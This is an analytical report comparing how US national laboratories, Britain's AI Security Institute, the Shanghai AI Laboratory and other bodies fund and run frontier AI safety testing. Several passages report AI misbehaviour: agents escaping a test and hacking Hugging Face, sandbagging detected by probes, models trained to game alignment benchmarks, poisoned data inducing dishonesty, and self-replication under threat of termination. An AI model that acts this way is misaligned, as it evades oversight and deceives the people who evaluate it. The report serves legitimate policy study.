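Future budgets are uncertain. Congress had not passed the mission's 2027 funding by late November, and the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), selected projects aren't guaranteed funding either, because the department can still cancel them during negotiations.

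Some of the labs' scientific work would be useful for testing AI. Brookhaven leads GridFM 2.0, which aims to simulate up to a billion power-grid scenarios in 24 hours. At that speed, it could simulate all of the roughly 50 million pairs of line failures on a grid with 10,000 lines in a little over an hour. Testers could then check an AI agent's claims about the grid against a complete list of the grid's weak points.

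### Company models in the laboratories

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations that wanted to support the Genesis Mission. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. A wider group, the Genesis Mission Consortium, followed in February 2026. It had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

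Partners' commitments grew from just over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November. Most of this seems to be computing, access to models and "tokens" (prepaid use of a company's AI) rather than cash. A company can value these services at list price even if they cost much less to provide, so the total is not equivalent to the same amount in grants.

OpenAI takes part under a memorandum of understanding with the department, which sets up a way to share information and work out later agreements on particular projects. It doesn't commit either side to safety testing, though a later agreement could.

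The most significant deployment for the weapons laboratories is on Venado, where OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install its reasoning models for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Venado moved to a classified network later that year, so cleared scientists can use the models on classified problems. Google has also offered all 17 laboratories early access to its AI tools for science, and Livermore had made Claude available to its staff before Trump's order against Anthropic.

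Scientists at a laboratory that uses a model every day learn a lot about where the model fails, and they could report errors that no benchmark would catch. But everyday use, like the AI Jam sessions, tests how useful a model is rather than how dangerous it is.

### How many projects concern AI safety

The Department of Energy (2026) has published the title, leader and institution of each of the 278 projects it selected in July. These make up 94% of the first year's 297 projects.

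The count below includes a project only if its title shows that its main purpose is to test, secure, check or explain an AI system. It leaves out projects that use AI to make something else safer, such as a nuclear waste site, and projects that measure only how useful AI is. The second exclusion matters because every Phase I team has to evaluate its AI in some way. The department wants evidence of faster discovery or better predictions, which is a reasonable way to test a scientific tool but doesn't show whether the tool is dangerous.

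Eight projects meet the rule:

| Leader | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Marwan Krunz | University of Arizona | Resistance to attacks on scientific AI |
| Jiang Li | Old Dominion University | Guardrails that protect AI-driven research from tampering |
| Qinghua Li | University of Arkansas | Resistance to attacks on AI models in power grids |
| Xiaorui Liu | North Carolina State University | Defence of AI agents in research |
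| Bogdan Nicolae | Argonne | Tracing threats in the Genesis Mission's own systems |
| Habeeb Olufowobi | University of Texas at Arlington | Trust and resilience in AI that controls scientific equipment |
| Jinzhen Wang | University of North Carolina at Charlotte | Assurance and control of errors in AI-assisted computing |
| Jielun Zhang | University of North Dakota | Resistance to attacks on AI models for batteries |

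That is 2.9% of the list. If all eight are Phase I projects, together they will cost $4 million to $6 million, or between 1% and 2% of the estimated total.

A looser rule would add seven projects, raising the count to 15, or 5.4%. David Gleich's project at Purdue, for example, concerns the provenance of scientific foundation models, which may mean tracing a model's output to its sources. Others have titles that mention "interpretable", "safe" or "verifiable" AI for a particular job, such as predicting metal fatigue or cooling a data centre. The list excludes the 19 projects added after July, but even if all of them concerned AI safety, the strict count would reach only 27 of 297, or 9%.

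Most of the eight deal with attacks on the AI that scientists use. For instance, an intruder might alter the readings an AI relies on to run an experiment, ruining the result or damaging the equipment. This work is close to Oak Ridge's research on attacks. No title on the list mentions testing frontier models for dangerous knowledge, deception or hidden goals.

National laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects, but only one of the eight. Their share of the work may be larger, because a laboratory may also be a partner in a project that a university leads. Every Phase I team must include at least two of three kinds of partner: a laboratory or scientific user facility, a company, and a university or non-profit.

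Titles don't reliably show whether a project includes safety work. A team building an AI to control a fusion reactor may spend months checking that it is safe without saying so in the title. The department also had some interest in reliability when it wrote the call. One focus area, "Trustworthy AI for Scientific Software", covers tools that guarantee numerical correctness, record where results came from and report how uncertain they are. The department explained in March 2026 that commercial coding tools lacked the trustworthiness that science requires, though those tools have improved since.

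The count also leaves out safety work with other funding, such as Livermore's grid testbeds and the NNSA's red teaming, whose costs are not public. It can't show what share of all laboratory spending on AI goes to safety, but it does show that the Genesis Mission has not made safety research a priority.

### The dispute over research money

Even before the mission formally started, scientists worried that it would hurt other research. On 20 November 2025 the Energy Department created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and an Office of Fusion. Cho, a science journalist, reported fears that the department would carve them out of its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, with an annual budget of $8.2 billion.

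Almeida (2026) reported in the spring that nuclear physicists at the laboratories had learned in March that their 2026 programme budgets would fall by about a third. According to the report, Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady, but the department had moved money from traditional grants to the Genesis Mission. The report appeared on the blog of a company that sells help with grant applications, so it needs better confirmation.

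Its general claim is plausible, though. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that most of the mission's early money came from the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own research funds. Some new money also came from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. If a new programme draws on a level budget, something else has to shrink. The $320 million in first awards equals only about 4% of the Office of Science's budget, but a loss of that size would be severe if it fell on a few small fields.

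Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, discussed concerns about the rest of the department's research budget in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (American Institute of Physics, 2026). He told FedScoop that the mission itself was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress made it "their own".

More money from Congress might ease the competition with other fields, but it would not settle whether those fields lost funds to the mission in 2026. A public comparison of what each research programme expected to receive that year and what it got would strengthen the critics' case, but none appears to exist.

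The administration's plans for 2027 are much clearer. It openly wants to move money from some fields of science towards AI. Its budget request would cut the Energy Department's modelling of the earth and environment by 76% and have what remains concentrate on "harnessing AI", AIP reported. The request would cut the division that pays for the science laboratories' supercomputers by only 1%.

Safety researchers at the laboratories may also lose from this. Los Alamos used its internal research fund to pay for its biology experiment with ChatGPT, and IFP lists funds of this kind among the Genesis Mission's sources of money. A proposal to repeat the experiment with better models may now have to compete with the mission for funding.

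### Chandler

The three weapons laboratories have trained their own prototype language model, named Chandler after a city in Arizona that lies roughly between them. It is meant to learn from data that the laboratories can't easily share, even with one another.

They used federated training, in which the data stays put and the model travels:

1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and computers.
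2. It sends out the updated weights, but not the data.
3. Software averages the three sets of weights into a single model.
4. Each laboratory receives the averaged model and begins the next round.

For example, if the three copies end a round with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one weight, the shared model gets the simple average, 0.4. Sandia led the project with money from the NNSA's computing programme. A memorandum between the laboratories set the rules for exchanging weights, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*, which reprints Sandia's announcement.

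The announcement doesn't give the model's size or any test scores, so Chandler can't be compared with commercial models. The NNSA wants to train and retrain models on classified data for years to come, and Chandler matters mostly because it shows that the laboratories can do this across three sites and two makers' chips.

Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who led the project, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission because they lack the laboratories' specialised data. His statement partly supports Khlaaf's view that a chatbot can't reveal secrets it never learned, but a model that does badly on most weapons questions might still work out one sensitive answer.

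Chandler also raises a safety problem that the laboratories would have to solve themselves. Even if the data stays in place, the model's weights could memorise secrets from it, and a user at one laboratory might then extract what another had put in. The team is still studying how to stop the model from memorising or repeating its training data.

This model would be an excellent subject for interpretability research because the laboratories hold both its weights and its training data, which outsiders never have for a frontier model. The laboratories also know which facts are secret and which laboratory supplied each one. Researchers could plant harmless invented facts in one laboratory's data, train the model, and look for the internal features that represent those facts. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone has tried this.

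### Staff and pay

The Energy Department counts about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff across its laboratories. No laboratory publishes how many of them test frontier models or study the models' internals. Published papers set a very low minimum. Four people wrote up the Los Alamos biology experiment, and four Livermore researchers worked on the improved autoencoder. Many more must contribute to testbeds, attack research and secret testing, but the total can't be reliably estimated even to the nearest hundred.

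No public survey compares the pay of AI safety researchers at laboratories and companies, but job advertisements give a rough idea. In 2025 Anthropic offered interpretability researchers $315,000 to $560,000 a year, excluding any shares in the company. Laboratory advertisements for machine-learning researchers generally stayed below about $250,000. The laboratories can still pay more than most of the government because their staff work for contractors. Ordinary federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 that year, and the cap is a bigger problem for CAISI than for Los Alamos.

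A physicist may accept a lower salary at a national laboratory for its equipment, job security or classified work. The laboratories have much less to offer someone who wants to study the internals of the newest models, since AI companies have those models and also pay more.

Security clearance requirements further shrink the pool of candidates. Only US citizens can hold a Q clearance, which excludes many AI researchers in the United States. Across the government, top secret clearances took about eight months on average in 2025, nearly as long as a Phase I project. The Energy Department does not appear to publish a current average for its own clearances. A new employee can do unclassified work while waiting, but a laboratory that needs a language-model expert for a nuclear test next month must find one who is already cleared.

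Teaching a cleared weapons scientist to test a chatbot is probably quicker than hiring an AI researcher and waiting for a security clearance. That works for red teaming, which mostly requires knowledge of weapons. Interpretability takes longer to learn, and a weapons scientist would have to give up other work to learn it.

### Training and moves between employers

Gil has said that the Genesis Mission aims to teach tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI in research, according to Tech Policy Press. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). An older programme, the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, sends doctoral students to a national laboratory for about 12 weeks.

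These programmes will produce scientists who use AI well. Some will become good judges of when it is wrong, which is useful for testing. But none of the programmes seems aimed at people who want to study dangerous abilities or hidden goals. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supported Shone and Dunlap's work on backdoors and unlearning, comes closer to that aim.

Cuts elsewhere may reduce the supply of students. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, told a hearing that the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists", AIP reported. Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Tech Policy Press that a lack of funding had limited the university's computer science department to three new graduate research scholars. But that limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts can't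 be the original cause.

People move between government and the AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's centre in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Gil ran IBM's research division before joining the Energy Department. These moves spread knowledge in both directions, but testers may hesitate to embarrass a company they hope to join.

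Moves to and from the laboratories are harder to trace. Nobody keeps a public register of them, and the best-documented cases involve senior officials rather than the scientists who do the testing. It is therefore impossible to say whether the laboratories are losing their AI specialists to companies, or how quickly.

The cost of a larger effort is easier to estimate. If a laboratory researcher costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, a team of 20 working on interpretability would cost $8 million a year. That is less than 2% of the $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission in the Senate's draft. The team could do most of its computing on machines the government already owns.

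## How other countries use public laboratories

Britain employs more than 100 technical staff to test and study frontier models, in a new institute rather than an old national laboratory. In China, a state-backed laboratory that builds its own models also publishes assessments of frontier risks. France and South Korea gave the work to existing research bodies, and Japan set up an institute inside an existing agency. The British institute appears to have published the most, but this is only weak evidence for creating new institutes, because CAISSI is also new and has stopped publishing.

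### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes its design as "like a startup in the government". It is part of a government department, so ministers set its budget and can change its purpose without a new law. Its scientists work directly for the government, unlike those at most American national laboratories, who work for contractors.

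It has recently become harder to tell which department is in charge of AISI. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a House of Commons committee's September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the minister for AI at the Cabinet Office and at a merged department for business, science and trade. In late November, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

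AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, and the money looks fairly secure. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT, the science department, set aside £240 million for AISI from a research budget covering the four years to March 2030, or £60 million a year. The chancellor added £120 million in October 2026 for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends the extra money over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year.

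AISI's current budget is as much as £660,000 per technical employee, though it also covers research grants and policy and operations staff. AISI pays less than AI companies do, but according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has still recruited very good technical people. Its senior staff have included people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

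AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it does not need its own supercomputer. The main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as many as Venado at Los Alamos. At 30% of its rated speed, Isambard-AI could train a million-feature sparse autoencoder on a 70-billion-parameter model in about 25 minutes, but a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take it nearly 10 years.

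The British government has committed £1 billion to a 20-fold expansion of the national AI research resource, which includes Isambard-AI. A single machine 20 times as fast as Isambard-AI would still need about six months for that training run. Like the American laboratories, Britain therefore has plenty of computing power for research on models but too little to build one that rivals the best.

### What AISI studies and publishes

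AISI works on several questions that the American laboratories have mostly left to companies. Its alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its researchers on "control" look for ways to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned. Other teams study cyberattacks, safeguards and AI's influence on people's opinions.

AISI also has more than £15 million for grants. Its Alignment Project gives outside researchers money and computing power from governments, companies and philanthropists. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told the technology site DIGIT that alignment research was moving too slowly relative to AI development.

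Some of this research looks inside models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that probes of a model's internal states were better than checks of its behaviour at spotting models that hid their abilities. However, the probes also raised false alarms, and the study's ten models were too few for reliable statistics. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI, used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta that the American national laboratories could also have used.

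The broadest publication from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. It covers more than 30 models and combines their results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combining results protects companies that let AISI test unreleased models, but it makes the report less useful to someone choosing between two products.

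The length of some hacking tasks that AI can complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, AI could complete tasks eight times as long after two years.

The announcement also says that AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. This claim could be right even though it sounds more alarming than the result of Active Site's trial, because a beginner may get real help with one step and still fail at the next.

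AISI has also measured how long open-weight models, which can be run without a closed service's safeguards, take to match closed models at hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Combining the two AISI results gives a rough idea of what the gap means. If task length doubles every eight months, an open-weight model that is *m* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*m*/8) times as long as the best closed model can:

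| Months behind | Length of task, compared with the best closed model |
|---|---|
| 4 | 71% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 10 | 42% |

The calculation assumes that the eight-month rate has continued and applies to open-weight models too. If so, a public laboratory could wait about half a year and then examine comparable hacking ability in a model it fully controls, but attackers would get the same model on the same day.

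One of AISI's largest experiments, on political persuasion, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

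AISI could run a trial this large because a conversation requires only a computer at each end, whereas Los Alamos had to equip and supervise each of its ten volunteers at a bench. The difference in size helps explain why a new institute without its own laboratories could produce strong evidence quickly, but it is little indication of which institution is better at experiments.

### Early access without legal power

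AISI has tested unreleased models from the leading American companies and found dozens of vulnerabilities. No law requires the companies to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI relies too heavily on early access, and point out that Parliament would have to pass legislation to change this.

AISI's access broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

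Seventeen days passed between the first report of the request and the report of its withdrawal. That interruption is short for a research programme but long for a test before release, since the US process for hacking tests gives the government up to 30 days with a new model and a similar delay would use up more than half of them. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

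The episode shows that AISI depends on others for access to models, and moving its staff into an older laboratory would not change that. Most of the best models come from American companies, so a foreign tester needs the company's agreement and at least the tolerance of the US government. Britain could pass a law to fine companies that refuse to hand over a model, but a company might then have to choose which government to obey.

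British politicians were already asking whether voluntary arrangements were enough. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government was considering legal duties for developers. The minister later promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government began to examine whether its cybersecurity bill should cover AI systems that escape human oversight.

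Britain's next public laboratory will rely on the companies even more directly. The October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the public contribution. The arrangement is reasonable for this work, but would be a poor one for a body that had to publish unfavourable findings about its donors.

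### Britain's older laboratories

The National Physical Laboratory, founded in 1900, maintains Britain's standards of measurement. Since 2022 it has helped run the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution. It will probably contribute to AI testing mainly by developing methods rather than by investigating dangerous models. For example, a measurement laboratory can work out how much a model's score would change if another team repeated the test with different wording, and report that uncertainty with the score.

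AISI is now moving into the same field, since the October funding covers technical standards as well as tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to also help private testing firms become trusted suppliers. AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which is a good reason to leave part of this work to the National Physical Laboratory.

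The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, has specialists in chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. It is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024. That laboratory is a partnership rather than a single site, and its other partners include AISI, the intelligence agency GCHQ and several universities. Dstl described its finances in 2024–25 as tight, so it may have little spare capacity to run tests for others.

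The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. It does similar work to the American weapons laboratories but has a different legal form, because the Ministry of Defence took direct ownership in 2021 and ended the private companies' contract to run it. AWE does not appear to have published anything about testing frontier models.

Like CAISI, AISI would need cleared experts to judge a model's answers about warhead design, and AWE's physicists could do this. The physicists may also be able to learn from the NNSA's tests, because Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement. No other foreign laboratory has such broad access to American nuclear secrets. It is not publicly known whether the two governments have used the agreement for AI.

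Britain also has expertise in cyberattacks at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In March 2026, the centre reported on a realistic simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. The centre added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. It is now working with AISI on how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

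### The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, founded in 2020 with state backing, develops the Intern family of models. It also publishes some of the most detailed risk assessments by any public laboratory. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas of risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, ran the biological and chemical tests.

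The February 2026 edition, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, retested five of those areas: hacking, persuasion, deception, AI that develops AI without adequate control, and AI that copies itself. It left out the biological and chemical tests. The researchers chose 13 models that were available by the end of January 2026. Eight came from Chinese companies and five from American ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven of the 13 were open-weight.

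The hacking tests had two parts. In the first, called "capture the flag," a model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Models with better general reasoning did better, but all had trouble with long plans and complex software. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. The second part used 32 simulated environments to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, from searching for a weakness to producing a working exploit.

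Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce each risk. Their main findings were:

| Risk | What the researchers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Repeated contests between an attacking and a defending AI | The contests helped the defender repair more weaknesses |
| Persuasion | Whether one model could change another's opinions | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive; extra training cut shifts in opinion by up to 62% |
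| Deception | Training data that contained some flawed examples | Flawed examples making up 1–5% of the data were enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled development | Agents that save memories and build their own tools | Safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
| Self-replication | Agents under repeated threat of termination | Some models showed dangerous failures |

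The deception result is probably the most useful for other laboratories. If 1% of a 10,000-example training set is flawed, a developer could easily overlook those 100 examples. Reducing the share of flawed examples helped only slightly, so cleaning most of the data may not be enough. A laboratory that adapts an open-weight model to its own scientific data could run this experiment before relying on the adapted model.

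The persuasion result needs more caution because the updated tests measured how much models persuaded other models, while AISI's experiment measured changes in people's opinions. Arguments that persuade a language model may not persuade a person, and vice versa.

The laboratory builds models and also grades its competitors' models, a conflict of interest that the rules for American FFRDCs are meant to avoid. None of the 13 models was its own, so it did not grade its own models, but the report also doesn't show how they compare. The report's description of the selection mentions models from Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, but none are in its list of tested models. The wording may be left over from the earlier edition, which tested a different set.

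Because the laboratory builds models, its researchers can train one to misbehave, try a remedy and train it again, which most government testers lack the equipment or experience to do. They present their work under the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance together, like a line that rises at 45 degrees on a graph. But the models they selected for assessment had already been released, so the assessment could not have delayed a release or changed a model beforehand.

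China has other public institutes in this field. In the same month, researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related organisations published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another set of tests for frontier risks. The Shanghai laboratory's choices therefore do not necessarily reflect Chinese government policy.

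### France, South Korea, Japan and the European Union

France created its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without building a new laboratory. INESIA is a network of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of digital specialists. The economy ministry and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat steer it.

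Each member brings a different skill. LNE has tested and certified industrial products for more than a century, and in 2021 it published a certification standard for how organisations design, test and maintain AI systems. A certificate shows that a company follows a sound process, but not that a particular model is safe. Inria can supply research on new methods, and ANSSI knows how attackers work. The arrangement took little time or money to set up, but someone still has to persuade four organisations with other duties to assign their best people to the same test.

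In November 2024, South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory founded in 1976. ETRI has long experience with international technical standards, and in 2025 it reported that it was leading work on a standard for red teaming AI systems. This is a sensible speciality for a country that has its own AI companies but few of the world's strongest models, because a standard can influence tests of models built elsewhere.

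Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body under the economy ministry. The institute works with about ten ministries and agencies. In September 2024 it published two guides, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and one on how to red-team it. The guides help companies test their own products but don't assess how dangerous any particular model is.

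The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's scientific service, with laboratories in several countries. Its site in Seville hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 to help the Commission examine large online platforms. In 2025 the centre's researchers reviewed about 100 studies of problems with AI benchmarks, such as tests that models had already seen in training and scores that companies used mainly for marketing.

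The Joint Research Centre has an advisory role, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and fine companies that refuse. These enforcement powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026. AISI has no such powers, so a Centre scientist in Seville could work for an institution with a legal right to access a model, while a better-funded British team could only ask for it. The Commission would still need staff able to examine the models for that right to be of much use.

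### Joint tests

The British and American institutes tested models together from the beginning. In late 2024 they examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that on 23 July 2026 they published a joint assessment of an open-weight model's hacking ability. The model was apparently Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced a week earlier. Because the model was open-weight, the two governments did not have to negotiate with Moonshot before testing it.

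A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in November 2024. Its members included Britain, the United States, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Commission, but not China. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its early exercises concentrated on methods:

- In November 2024 members ran common tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the results.
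- In early 2025 they tested two models in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.
- By July 2025 they had tested AI agents on tasks such as fraud, the leaking of sensitive data and cyberattacks.

Testers need research on methods before they can compare results. Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the scores could easily differ by 14 points even if both institutes did everything correctly. With 1,000 tasks each, that gap shrinks to about 4 points.

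Two teams' results can differ because of procedure as well as chance. One team may let an agent make 50 attempts and the other only 10, or one may supply a tool that the other leaves out. Adding more tasks will not remove disagreement caused by procedure, so the teams have to agree on one procedure or run both versions.

Inspect, AISI's free program for running tests, lets different teams use the same tasks and settings. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report also cites Inspect. Chinese and Western testers could therefore repeat each other's experiments on open-weight models without a diplomatic agreement, at least where the subject is not secret.

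Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons are much harder to share because the questions themselves are sensitive. Cooperation on these tests probably has to be limited to governments that already exchange nuclear secrets.

### An old laboratory or a new institute

The table compares the main bodies. "None known" means that no arrangement appears to be public.

| Body | Who controls it | Access to models | Computing and staff | What it publishes |
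|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | A government department | Early access by voluntary agreement | Priority on public supercomputers; more than 100 technical staff | Trends, experiments, research on model internals, free software |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China | State-backed research institution | Models already available, and its own | Enough to train models; safety staff unknown | Risk assessments, remedies, models |
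| INESIA, France | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Joint tests; early access to models: none known | Those of its four members | Its members' standards and research; joint tests |
| AI Safety Institute at ETRI, South Korea | Government-funded laboratory | Joint tests; early access to models: none known | Draws on ETRI; no separate figure known | Work on standards; joint tests |
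| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Agency under the economy ministry | Joint tests; early access to models: none known | No separate figure known | Guides to evaluation and red teaming; joint tests |
| Joint Research Centre, European Union | European Commission | The Commission has legal powers to request it | Own laboratories; no separate figure for AI safety known | Reviews and research on methods |

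AISI's record supports the case for a new institute. It hired more than 100 technical people in under three years, and it could assign them to study alignment and hidden abilities because it had no older mission. The American laboratories have more scientists and larger computers, but they have published almost nothing on hidden goals in frontier models. An established laboratory tends to study AI as it relates to its existing work.

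But CAISSI is just as new. The United States and Britain founded their institutes in the same month, and both institutes have worked through voluntary agreements with mostly the same companies. CAISSI has far less money and no permanent leader, which suggests that money and political support matter at least as much as an institution's age.

Old laboratories have advantages that money cannot quickly reproduce. AISI could not build up AWE's decades of classified weapons knowledge in a few years. It can pay others to run bench or electrical experiments, as it has paid for a large hacking trial, but it then depends on their facilities and timetable. Old laboratories are also harder to redirect. The British and American institutes have both changed their names since 2023 to suit new governments' priorities, while Los Alamos has had the same central task under every president since Truman.

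The best arrangement may therefore be a new institute that obtains the models, sets the methods and publishes what it can, while established laboratories handle secret questions and physical experiments. The TRAINS Taskforce is set up this way on paper. Britain has a stronger institute than the United States, but there is no public evidence of a link between it and the British nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States has the stronger laboratories, but its central institute is weak.

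Six or seven cases are too few to show that this design works best. Even if three countries had used old laboratories, three had created new institutes, and every new institute had published more than every old laboratory, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six bodies publish most, and two of them separate the types completely, one with the new institutes on top and one with the old laboratories. Chance alone would therefore produce a complete separation one time in ten.

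The real cases don't divide neatly into new institutes and old laboratories. South Korea's institute is new but sits inside an old laboratory, and INESIA is a new name for a group of existing bodies, so someone could classify either as new or old to suit their argument. Governments also didn't choose between the two at random. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety and funded the work, so its institute would probably have published a lot wherever the government had housed it. Counting publications also favours open institutes over weapons laboratories, whose most important findings may be secret.

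Governments would learn more from a direct comparison of two teams than from another survey of countries. AISI and an American weapons laboratory could test the same open-weight model on the same list of subjects for the same number of working days, without seeing each other's results until both had finished. Referees with security clearance could then count how many dangerous abilities each team found that the other missed.

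## Should governments or companies lead safety science?

Any public body that a country chooses to test AI needs the cooperation of the companies that build the models. The case for letting national laboratories lead is strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for deception or loss of control, where they have published little. Companies know their own models best, but they choose what outsiders may see. In November 2026 the non-profit METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but the company had removed most of the key evidence.

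### The case for public laboratories

Supporters of the laboratories can argue that some safety testing requires classified knowledge. A company cannot judge a model's most sensitive answers about nuclear weapons, and governments also hold secrets about germ weapons, nerve agents and cyberattacks, which widens the laboratories' claim considerably. But testing whether a model deceives its developers or has hidden goals doesn't require those secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to game those benchmarks.

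Developers also have an interest in findings that play down risk. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they pick. Anthropic's risk reports illustrate the problem. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In May, METR had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with sample-size and framing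 problems (METR, 2026).

Anthropic could fairly answer that METR knows all this because Anthropic showed it the private report. Critics also oversimplify the company's incentives, since a developer may want to exaggerate its models' abilities as well as play them down. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about safety but attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings appeared. Either motive is a reason to have an outside body measure those abilities, but that body should not itself depend on the models, and the Energy Department increasingly does.

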